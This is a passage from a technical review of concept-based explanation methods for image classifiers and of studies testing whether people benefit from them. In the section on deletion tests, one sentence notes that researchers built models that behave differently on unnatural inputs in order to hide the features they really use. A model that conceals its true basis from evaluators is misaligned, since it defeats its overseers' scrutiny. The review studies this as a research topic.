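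They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This is sensible because the explanation then concerns the kind of picture the network was built for. However, few collections come with concept labels, and a similar probe dataset also preserves any correlation in the training data. If the network learned from pictures in which only triangles were red, the probe dataset will entangle "red" with "triangle" too.

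### Concepts that are hard to learn

A concept explanation suggests that the network first recognises a simple concept, such as a bed, and then uses it to recognise a bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts are simpler than the classes. They trained linear classifiers to recognise BRODEN's concepts from the features of a network trained on ImageNet, then compared the results with how well the scene network recognised its classes. They used average precision, which is high when pictures of the concept or class are ranked first, and adjusted it for how common each one was. The median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. On a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3 per cent for attributes and 65.9 per cent for species.

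Even the most important concepts in an explanation could be harder to recognise than the class itself. One method's most important concepts for "bathroom" were "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", and all five were harder to recognise than a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, which they call a necessary condition for a correct explanation.

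The finding is a good reason for doubt, but the comparison favours the classes. The whole scene network was trained to recognise scenes, while each concept was predicted with only a linear formula on features learned for other purposes. (Features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results.) A network could also use weak evidence for a toilet without recognising toilets reliably. Excluding difficult concepts would therefore avoid some wrong explanations but miss some correct ones.

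Some concepts may be difficult only because a flat boundary can't separate their examples from other pictures. Suppose striped pictures have activations near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and other pictures have activations near (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no CAV.

Concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2022, allow for such cases. Wenkmann and Garreau describe them as using a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. In their tests, the regions became more stable with more random pictures, much as CAVs do, but the computing time grew with the square of N instead of in proportion to it. A curved region also has no single direction that applies to every picture, which makes sensitivity harder to define. If all the striped pictures show grass, the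 region can include grass as easily as a CAV can.

### Scores that absorb other concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, attribute much of the difficulty of interpreting concept tests to the habit of testing one concept at a time. If a network relies on a patient's sex and the patients' incomes differ by sex, a test of income alone will find a connection, which is an example of omitted-variable bias. This can happen even if the correlation is absent from the training data, as long as it is present in the images used for the test.

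In their clearest demonstration, the researchers trained a network to classify skin lesions, then added an artificial microscope lens to some of the test pictures. The lens was absent from the training pictures, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. Across nine versions of the test set, they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, reaching 12 per cent of the total for all the concepts and classes. The scores based on CAVs stayed high and fluctuated.

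A second test used a network that had learned to associate the lens with melanoma. The researchers added a timestamp to many of the test pictures that contained the lens. The ordinary CAV's share for the timestamp varied from 0.5 to 11 per cent across test sets, while the pattern-based CAV's stayed at about 9 per cent. The pattern-based version was steadier but still attributed importance to a feature that the network had never learned.

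ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) analyses all the labelled concepts and the correct answer jointly. It finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations, then divides the variance of the activations among the concepts, starting with the one with the greatest weight in the combination. Suppose sex alone explains 40 per cent of the variance, income alone explains 10 per cent, and the two together explain 41 per cent. Separate tests would attribute 10 per cent to income. ICON, starting with sex, attributes 40 per cent to sex and 1 per cent to income, and reports the remaining 59 per cent as unexplained.

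In both tests with skin lesions, ICON gave the unfamiliar feature less than 1 per cent of the total in the last two layers. It did respond when a network had learned the lens. Across ten networks trained with the lens in an increasing share of the melanoma pictures, the lens's share of the total rose from about zero to 43 per cent. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true importance of each concept, ICON's error in the two layers before the output was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competing method. ICON's errors were clearly smaller but still substantial.

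Unlike TCAV, ICON requires somebody to label every test picture for every concept. Rane and colleagues found that about 250 pictures were enough in their simulation. ICON also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, and it cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. A large unexplained share is a sign that something is missing, which may be either an unlabelled concept or one that the network encodes non-linearly.

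ICON gives shared variance to the strongest concept, a convention Rane and colleagues chose to reduce false alarms, but this can make it miss concepts the network uses. If a network uses both sex and income and the two are closely correlated, ICON may give income almost no share. In the middle layers, ICON measures how much of the activations a concept accounts for, which is closer to what the network encodes than to what it uses. Rane and colleagues look for concepts whose share persists up to the output and recommend checking those with a separate test.

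They did this for a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also pointed to body mass index and several other health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent.

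## Concepts found automatically, and measures of faithfulness

Methods such as TCAV miss any concept that nobody thought to test. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) therefore let an algorithm choose the concepts. For the class "basketball" in Inception V3, they found that the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. They then looked at 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them.

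### ACE

The ACE algorithm starts with pictures of one class (50 in the ImageNet experiments). It cuts each picture at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. That makes about 7,250 segments per class.

ACE then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the area around it with a constant value and records the activations at a late layer. K-means clustering groups segments with similar activations. ACE discards clusters that come from a single picture, as well as segments that lie far from the rest of their cluster. For example, this removes a patch of grass behind one police van but keeps asphalt, which is in almost every picture of a police van.

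In the last step, TCAV uses each cluster as a set of concept pictures. For police vans, the lettering "Police" scored as important and the asphalt did not. An analyst still has to choose the layer. Because the TCAV score counts only whether a concept's influence is positive or negative, the basketball result means that jerseys influenced the prediction more consistently than the ball, though not necessarily more strongly.

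Ghorbani and colleagues therefore checked the ranking in other ways. They looked for the smallest sufficient concepts, the smallest set that lets the network recognise the class when the rest of the picture is missing. They also looked for the smallest destroying concepts, the smallest set whose removal makes the network fail. On 1,000 new pictures from 100 classes, the top five concepts were enough to reach about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the pictures it had got right. Both tests count concepts rather than pixels, so a concept that covers much of the picture has an advantage.

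They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network recognised more than 80 per cent of these collages, whereas guessing would be right once in a thousand times. Scattered pieces of zebra skin, for example, were enough for the network to predict "zebra". This is good evidence that the segments contain what the network needs to recognise those classes, and that it hardly needs the shape of the animal.

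### CRAFT

Fel and colleagues object that ACE puts each segment in only one cluster and loses information when it discards outliers. Their method, CRAFT, also avoids ACE's filler by using rectangular crops, which modern networks are often trained on. It selects pictures by the network's prediction rather than the correct label, so the concepts for "shovel" can also come from pictures misclassified as shovels.

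CRAFT treats each crop as a mixture of concepts. It puts the activations of $n$ crops into a table $A$ with one row per crop and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

$$A\approx UW^{\mathsf T},\qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, minimises the squared differences between the two sides. Because no entry of $U$ or $W$ may be negative, concepts can only add to each other.

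Suppose a layer has three activations and CRAFT has found the vectors (2, 1, 0), which a person calls "stripes", and (0, 3, 0), which they call "grass". A picture with activations (4, 5, 1) then contains 2 units of stripes and 1 unit of grass, which together make (4, 5, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 1), belongs to neither concept.

Late layers tend to merge different properties of a class, which can make a concept hard to recognise. CRAFT can split such a concept into sub-concepts by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer on the 10 per cent of crops where the concept is strongest. It can also trace each concept back to the pixels and draw a separate heat map for it.

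To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output $Y$. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of concept $i$:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid \text{all other concepts fixed})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

This is the average share of the variation that remains when only concept $i$ can change. If one concept adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 1, with no interaction between them, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike the TCAV score, the index reflects the size of an effect but not its sign.

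Fel and colleagues compared the two scores with deletion curves. They removed concepts in order of importance by setting each one's amount to zero, then rebuilt the activations and plotted the logit. A good ranking makes the curve fall steeply. An insertion curve instead adds concepts, starting with the most important. On more than 100,000 images, the Sobol ranking gave steeper curves than the TCAV ranking.

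### The trouble with deletion

Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) that tests based on deleting a concept are unreliable, partly because it is unclear what counts as deleting one. ACE's test paints the concept's image segments grey, CRAFT's sets the concept's amount to zero, and others mask the region or fill it with plausible image content. Any of these methods may leave part of the concept in place or alter other concepts.

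Deletion also produces inputs or activations unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it processes ordinary pictures. Researchers had exploited this in earlier work on other kinds of explanation by building a model that behaved differently on such unnatural inputs, which hid the features it really used.

Deletion curves are also limited because they depend only on the order of the concepts. If three concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a logit, an explanation that lists their contributions as 100, 2 and 1 gets the same perfect curve. A steep curve is therefore some evidence that the ranking is right, but not that the sizes of the contributions are. However, Kumar and Ahuja's objections rest mostly on research about heat maps, and they left deletion tests out of their own experiments. How often these tests give misleading results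 for concepts is still unknown.

### Completeness

A ranking can be right and still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be far from sufficient to explain the predictions. They measure sufficiency with a surrogate, a second model that tries to produce the answer from the concepts alone. Theirs learns to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores, then passes them to the rest of the original network. The completeness score is

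$$\eta=\frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

For example, if the network is right 90 per cent of the time, the surrogate 70 per cent and guessing 10 per cent, completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a model that combines independent yes-or-no concepts by "exclusive or". With two concepts, it answers yes when exactly one is present. Knowing only one concept is no better than guessing, so either concept alone has a completeness of 0, while both together have a completeness of 1. Their ConceptSHAP score divides the total fairly by averaging what each concept adds across every order of adding them, which gives each concept 0.5 here.

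Accuracy in this formula means agreement with the correct labels. A surrogate can therefore score well without reproducing the network's mistakes, which are often what a user wants explained. The surrogate is itself a network with a hidden layer of 500 units. Kumar and Ahuja object that a reader sees a short list of concepts and cannot do the surrogate's calculation, so a high score may reflect the surrogate's flexibility more than the quality of the explanation.

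### A linear surrogate by hand

Their alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), has nothing to train. It multiplies the amount of each concept by the importance that the explanation gives it for a class, then adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance and $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's logit. A reader would do roughly this sum to get from the concepts to the answer.

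Suppose the final layer weights the three activations in the earlier picture, (4, 5, 1), by (1, 0.5, 2) for "zebra" and (0, 1, 3) for "horse". One unit of stripes, (2, 1, 0), adds 2.5 to the zebra logit and 1 to the horse logit. One unit of grass adds 1.5 to the zebra logit and 3 to the horse logit.

| | Zebra logit | Horse logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units of stripes | 5 | 2 |
| 1 unit of grass | 1.5 | 3 |
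| Surrogate | 6.5 | 5 |
| Network | 8.5 | 8 |

The surrogate picks the right class, but its logits are off by 2 and 3. If these are the only two classes, it gives "zebra" a probability of 0.82, while the network gives 0.62. SURF reports errors in both logits and probabilities. The logit error is the average absolute difference, here 2.5. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.20, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

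The whole discrepancy comes from the third activation, which neither concept covers. Treating the remainder as a third concept would make the sums exact, but nobody could say what that concept means. Some methods include such a remainder, and Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero because an explanation cannot show it to a user.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that when the last step is a weighted sum, the error in a logit is at most the length of the remainder times the length of the weight vector. For "zebra", the limit is 1 × 2.29, and the actual error is 2. In this linear case, a concept's contribution is also the same however it is measured, so removing the stripes lowers the surrogate's logit by 5 and adding them to an empty picture raises it by 5. At earlier layers, where the rest of the network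 is not linear, different measures can give different contributions, and the contributions need not add up to the prediction.

Their experiments also suggest that a flexible surrogate does not always make an explanation look more faithful than it is. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, surrogates trained to recover the output from the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent compared with rebuilding the activations and using the original final layer.

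### Random concepts should score worse

To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja needed explanations whose quality they knew. They used a ResNet that sorts pictures into 101 categories. For the exact explanation, they took the final layer's weights, which form one vector per category, and used each vector's length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the vectors too. A sound measure should give worse scores as the explanation becomes more random.

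| Measure | Exact | Random importances | Random vectors and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |
| ICE's surrogate | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| SURF | 0 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |

The first number in each cell is the probability error, and the percentage is how often the surrogate and the network predicted the same category. With ConceptSHAP's surrogate, which Yeh and colleagues use to measure completeness, the fully random explanation scored far higher than the exact one. For the random explanation, the surrogate's logits were wrong by 168 on average, although its probabilities were nearly right. The surrogate in ICE, an earlier factorisation method, rebuilds the activations without using the importances, so randomising them does not change its score.

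SURF was the only one of the three to pass, but the test suits it because the exact explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate. The failures are still informative, especially ConceptSHAP's, since no reasonable measure should give random vectors the better score. ICE's failure is less serious because its surrogate can still test whether the concepts retain the information, a separate question from whether the importances are right.

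### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts automatically, allowing each method five concepts per category. The results on the same ResNet were as follows:

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same category chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
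| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |

MCD and HU-MCD represent a concept by several directions instead of one. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of concepts shared by all categories, with only a few active at a time. It did best of the methods compared, but even its surrogate shifted almost a fifth of the probability to the wrong categories. For a network that estimates age from a photograph, its surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

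They give two main reasons. Most of the methods find the concepts for a category using only pictures from that category, so the concepts for "horse" describe a picture of a zebra badly. Most also don't require the concepts to reproduce the logits. Using more concepts often didn't help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and they soon levelled off.

The low scores may also have a simpler cause, which is that the importances used for CRAFT and ICE are not weights that can be multiplied by an amount to get a logit. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, those for CRAFT were Sobol indices and those for ICE came from TCAV. CRAFT's errors were almost the same as those of the random explanation (0.883 and 3.17), yet its surrogate chose the right category 90.6 per cent of the time. This would be expected if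 the ranking were mostly right but the logits were far too small. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the network's final weights, which suit SURF's formula.

ICE may have suffered from this choice. As Kůr and colleagues describe it, an ICE explanation already multiplies the amount of each concept by a weight from the final layer, and these products add up to the rebuilt logit. The benchmark is therefore convincing evidence that a reader cannot add up Sobol indices or TCAV scores to get the prediction, but weaker evidence that the concepts behind them are wrong. SURF also applies only to the final layer, so it cannot establish whether concepts found earlier in a network are wrong.

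### FaCT and its cost

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the unexplained remainder by changing the network. They insert a sparse autoencoder at one layer and pass only the activations rebuilt from its concepts to the later layers, so anything the concepts fail to capture cannot influence the answer.

To make the contributions add up at any layer, they use B-cos networks, an existing design without the usual constant terms. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

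$$f(x)=(\hat w\cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w,x)|^{B-1}$$

The cosine factor depends on the input, but once the input is fixed, the output is a weighted sum. Several such layers in a row also reduce to one weighted sum for that input. FaCT can therefore divide a logit exactly among its concepts, even at an early layer. In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow accounted for 4.3 per cent of the logit.

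FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks. However, FaCT explains only networks of this special kind, so it can't explain an ordinary classifier already in use. Its autoencoders also have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, although only 8 to 32 can be active at each position.

Removing a concept can change the logit by a different amount than the concept's exact share of it. For example, a single unit with $B=2$, weights (0.6, 0.8) and two concepts with amounts (1, 1) has an output of 1.39, of which the second concept contributes 0.79. Without that concept, the output falls by 1.03 to 0.36, because removing it also changes the cosine. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested removal and found that deleting concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than using Sobol indices or gradients. At one layer,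 a few concepts that contribute to every decision caused much of the drop, but FaCT's order still did better when the researchers kept those concepts in place.

### What a reader can take from a good score

A good SURF score means the listed amounts and importances nearly reproduce the network's output on the test pictures. A reader can then trust the arithmetic, even for pictures the network misclassifies. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball picture that their network classified as volleyball, and found that concepts they interpreted as "ball", "jersey" and "limbs" contributed to both logits. If those names are right, this is a specific explanation of the confusion.

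The score doesn't measure whether the concepts' names are accurate. If the concept called "jersey" responds to any bright cloth, every contribution stays the same and the sum is still exact, but the reader draws the wrong conclusion. Kumar and Ahuja's sanity check includes an extreme case, an explanation with no error whose "concepts" are the network's own weights for each category. A reader learns from it only that the network classified the picture as a zebra because the picture scored high on the zebra vector.

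Yeh and colleagues note that if a set of concepts is nearly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on properties that are hard to explain. Kůr and colleagues say their guarantees do not establish that people can understand the concepts or use them to predict the network's answers.

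## Experiments in which people were given concept explanations

Researchers have tested whether people can understand and use concept explanations by asking them to recognise concepts in pictures, predict a model's answers or make decisions with a model's help. Recognising concepts is the easiest of these tasks, and success at it is the weakest evidence that the explanations help users.

### Recognising a concept

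In one of two tests of ACE's concepts with people, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants six pictures at a time and asked them to pick out the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used segments that ACE had grouped together, and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from BRODEN. Participants found the intruder 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

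In the other test, 30 participants compared four segments from one ACE concept with four random segments from pictures of the same class. They chose the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent of them used the most common word or a synonym.

The remaining disagreement can lead two readers to expect different behaviour from the network even when they see the same importance score for a concept. For one set of segments, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". If the network responds to faces, its score should change much more when the person turns away from the camera than if it responds to people in general.

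Even complete agreement on a name would not show that people understood the network. Participants did almost as well with pictures from BRODEN, which people had labeled independently of the network, so a set of pictures can pass the test without revealing anything about a model. Everyone may agree that a group of segments shows basketball jerseys and still not know whether a jersey raises the score for "basketball", or how the network would classify a player in a plain T-shirt. Ghorbani and colleagues did not ask participants such questions. Their tests show that the segments ACE groups together look alike to people, which is necessary for a readable explanation but far from sufficient.

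Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) set a harder recognition task in *ConEx*. Their 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, all from the same class and each illustrated with ten typical examples. Every participant judged concepts from three methods, and they chose correctly 72.1 per cent of the time for ConEx, 58.5 per cent for ACE and 34.3 per cent for MCD, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The task could not include a group without explanations, because the explanations were the answer choices. ACE's much lower score here suggests that its near-perfect result in the intruder test was partly due to easy questions.

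ConEx has a built-in advantage in such a test because its concepts are named before the network is involved, which makes them easy for people to recognise. A language model suggests phrases for each class, such as "floppy ears", and a separate segmentation model searches the pictures for them. ConEx then computes a CAV in the network it is meant to explain. The participants' answers are good evidence that the concepts are clear, but evidence that ConEx is faithful to the network has to come from the paper's computational tests.

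To evaluate FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed 38 volunteers the ten pictures that most strongly activated each concept and asked them to rate how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than single channels of an ordinary B-cos network. For each FaCT concept, some volunteers also saw maps of the pixels that had activated it and others did not. The maps raised the ratings, by about half a point on average for concepts from early layers.

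Some of that increase may be a statistical effect. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot results only for concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less without the maps. The volunteers were divided into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version. Some concepts will have had a low average because their raters happened to be strict, and a new group would probably have rated these higher even without maps. Chance may also have inflated the biggest increases, such as three points for a concept described as "background", because the researchers chose them for their size.

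A more basic problem is that nobody checked the volunteers' interpretations, so a person could give a concept five points and still be wrong about what activates it.

### Predicting the model's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test of what people have learned about a model. Participants study five pictures, each shown with the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predict the model's answers for seven new pictures without explanations. They do this three times and can look back at the pictures they have studied, so the test depends less on memory.

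Removing the explanations during the test matters because an explanation can give away the answer without teaching anything. If a method marked every picture the model called a wolf with a "W", participants would get every answer right without learning how the model recognises wolves.

The measure of success is

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy after studying with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after studying without them}}$$

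A utility above 1 means that the explanations helped. As in other tests of simulatability, a prediction counts as accurate if it matches the model's answer. Besides the group without explanations, the protocol has a control group that sees maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without the model. If this group also improved, it might be because people pay more attention when they have something extra to look at.

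Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested six kinds of heat map, with about 30 people in each group. In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves partly by the background. The second task used leaves from two plant families that most people cannot tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that another model often confused. In the first and third tasks, the model had misclassified half the pictures, so participants could not succeed just by recognizing the animals. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

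| Task | No explanation | Maps unrelated to the model | Best heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

Heat maps helped with the dogs and the leaves but not with the foxes. Colin and colleagues attributed this to a usual limitation of heat maps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing where to look is enough if the model relies on the background, but if it relies on the ears of both foxes, a viewer also needs to know what about the ears matters. The researchers supported this explanation by finding that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on only three tasks.

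They also compared utility with faithfulness, which they measured by deleting the most important pixels first. Methods that did well on this measure were not generally more useful to people, and in the first two tasks some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The same mismatch may occur with concept explanations, which researchers often rank by similar deletion tests, but the experiment did not test this because all six methods were heat maps.

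Fel and colleagues, several of whom had helped design the protocol, used it to compare CRAFT with heat maps. They report that CRAFT significantly improved performance on two of the three tasks. This is better evidence of understanding than a recognition test can provide, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new pictures and the protocol includes a group given no explanations.

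The size of the improvement over the best heat map in each task is better evidence of whether concepts supply the missing "what" than the number of successful tasks, because heat maps had also helped in two of the three. The tasks are also simple compared with explaining an ordinary classifier. Participants had to tell apart only two classes, and for the dogs a single rule about the background would help them a lot.

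In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) showed participants four predictions with an explanation for each and asked which prediction was correct. Colin and colleagues describe this as a measure of how well explanations help people distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, but they object that the HIVE team simplified some of the explanations to make the task easier. Simplifying the explanations can make a complicated method look more useful than it would be in practice, where its output isn't simplified first.

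In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could find a model's bias. They generated artificial pictures, so they knew which features influenced the classifier and could mark participants' answers as right or wrong. According to Colin and colleagues, neither concept explanations nor counterfactual ones (altered versions of a picture that change the model's answer) helped participants more than a baseline of example pictures without explanations.

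This result is more direct evidence against concept explanations than a low survey rating would be, because the task had a known answer and a baseline. It does not contradict the CRAFT result, because the two studies used different explanations, images and tasks. A participant may learn to predict a model's answers from a general impression of them without being able to name the feature behind them, as an engineer would need to do to remove a bias.

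### How many concepts people can handle

Some explanations list many concepts and give each a weight, so the reader can add up the evidence for a class. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this format on 125 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each worker saw ten photographs of scenes and had to say which of four classes a network had predicted.

Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked each concept as present or absent in the photograph, and the interface used their answers to calculate a score for each class. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead. No group worked without help.

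| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Accuracy at predicting the network's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations offer little or no advantage over examples, which also take less time. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference of 4.8 percentage points between explanations with 8 concepts and example pictures has a standard error of about 7 points, so the result is compatible with a moderate benefit from the concepts, no benefit or a small disadvantage.

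The researchers calculated accuracy for the three concept groups by taking the class with the highest score, given the concepts a participant had marked. They used only photographs for which this calculation gives the network's answer when all the concepts are marked correctly, so a participant who did so would have scored 100 per cent without knowing what the weights meant. The experiment shows that people miss many concepts and that these errors make the predictions less accurate, but it gives little evidence of whether the explanation taught them how the network works.

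Some of the errors may come from the concepts themselves. The concepts added in the longer lists may have been harder to see than the first eight. People might do better with 32 obvious objects than with eight obscure ones.

The paper's best-known recommendation is to use no more than 32 concepts, and its abstract describes explanations beyond this limit as much less useful in practice. However, no participant tried the prediction task with more than 32. The share of concepts they found fell by 11 percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts, but by only 4 more between 16 and 32. Their accuracy at predicting the network's output hardly changed.

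The limit of 32 concepts depends heavily on what people said they preferred. Participants saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the network, then chose the length they liked best. Eight concepts got 28 per cent of the choices, 16 got 33 per cent, 32 got 21 per cent and 64 got 6 per cent. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault may accept a longer list than a casual user would. As a rule of thumb for the public, 32 is reasonable and perhaps generous, but the experiment did not establish how many concepts people can handle.

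### Doctors and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave people a task and a concept bottleneck model to help with it. Participants could see which concepts the model had predicted, and some groups could also change them with sliders and watch the model update its answer. Koh and colleagues had found that such corrections make the models more accurate, but their evidence came only from simulation.

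In the first study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, some still in training, each looked at ten photographs of either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. A model predicted 22 clinical signs and then whether the growth was malignant. All the doctors saw the predicted signs and had sliders, and half also saw saliency maps. The model was right on seven of the ten photographs.

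The doctors' diagnoses were right 78.3 per cent of the time. Doctors who saw saliency maps were right 81.7 per cent of the time, and those who did not were right 75.0 per cent of the time. With six people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. No doctors made diagnoses from the pictures alone or with only the model's answer to help them. The study therefore cannot show whether the concepts improved the doctors' accuracy, or whether they would have done just as well without the model.

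Furby and colleagues also found that the doctors agreed with the model in 81.8 per cent of the 88 diagnoses for which they did not move the sliders. In the 32 for which they changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original answer 65.6 per cent of the time. The second figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent, and Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders helped doctors trust the model to the right degree.

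A simpler explanation is that the doctors, who decided when to use the sliders, probably used them more often when they already doubted the model. Agreeing 70 per cent of the time with a model that is 70 per cent accurate also doesn't mean that the trust is well placed, because people may agree with the model when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. A doctor who followed the model on a random seven out of ten pictures and contradicted it on the other three would be right only 58 per cent of the time on average.

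The second study had more participants and a proper control. Furby and colleagues asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play one game of blackjack alone and 14 with suggestions from a model. The model's concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Half the participants had a model that chose the best move 98.9 per cent of the time in earlier tests, and the other half had one that did so 81.3 per cent of the time. Within each half, groups of 13 got different amounts of explanation. The table shows how often the participants' moves matched a standard strategy guide.

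| What participants saw besides the suggested move | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders: people who used the sliders | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts and sliders: people who did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts, sliders and saliency maps: people who used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Concepts, sliders and saliency maps: people who did not | 83.4% | 83.5% |

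The two groups that saw only concepts did better than the two that saw no explanation, with a p-value of 0.042. This is the study's most direct evidence that concept explanations improved people's decisions, but it is fragile. The test was one-tailed, meaning it could detect only an improvement, and a test for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.08. Furby and colleagues also ran several other tests without adjusting for their number.

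The groups with sliders saw the same concepts, but with the more accurate model their averages were between 83.4 and 86.6 per cent, about the same as without any explanation. This is another reason for caution. If concepts alone raise accuracy by six points, the additional tools must have cancelled out the benefit. The sliders may have distracted players, but the high score in the concepts-only group may also have been luck.

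Even a real gain might have little to do with understanding the model. The display showed players the value of their hand, which they would otherwise have had to add up themselves. A beginner would find this total useful even if it came from a calculator. The researchers could have separated the benefit of seeing the total from the benefit of understanding the model by showing another group the same totals without connecting them to the model's suggestion.

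Participants given the more accurate model would also have done better by simply following its advice, if it performed as well in these games as it had in tests, where it scored 98.9 per cent. None of the groups using it came close to that figure. With a model this accurate, an explanation is useful mainly if it leads people to accept the advice, whereas people using the less accurate model also need to recognise bad advice.

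### Correcting a model through its concepts

People's corrections worked less well than the simulated ones, which is an important qualification to the results of Koh and colleagues. In the expert study and with the less accurate blackjack model, participants' changes generally made the concept values more accurate or left them about the same. But the models' final answers mostly stayed as accurate as before or got worse, and only the less accurate blackjack model sometimes improved.

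Furby and colleagues suggest that the models relied on different concepts from those people considered important. A doctor may correct a medically important sign without changing the model's answer. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 adjustments changed the predicted diagnosis.

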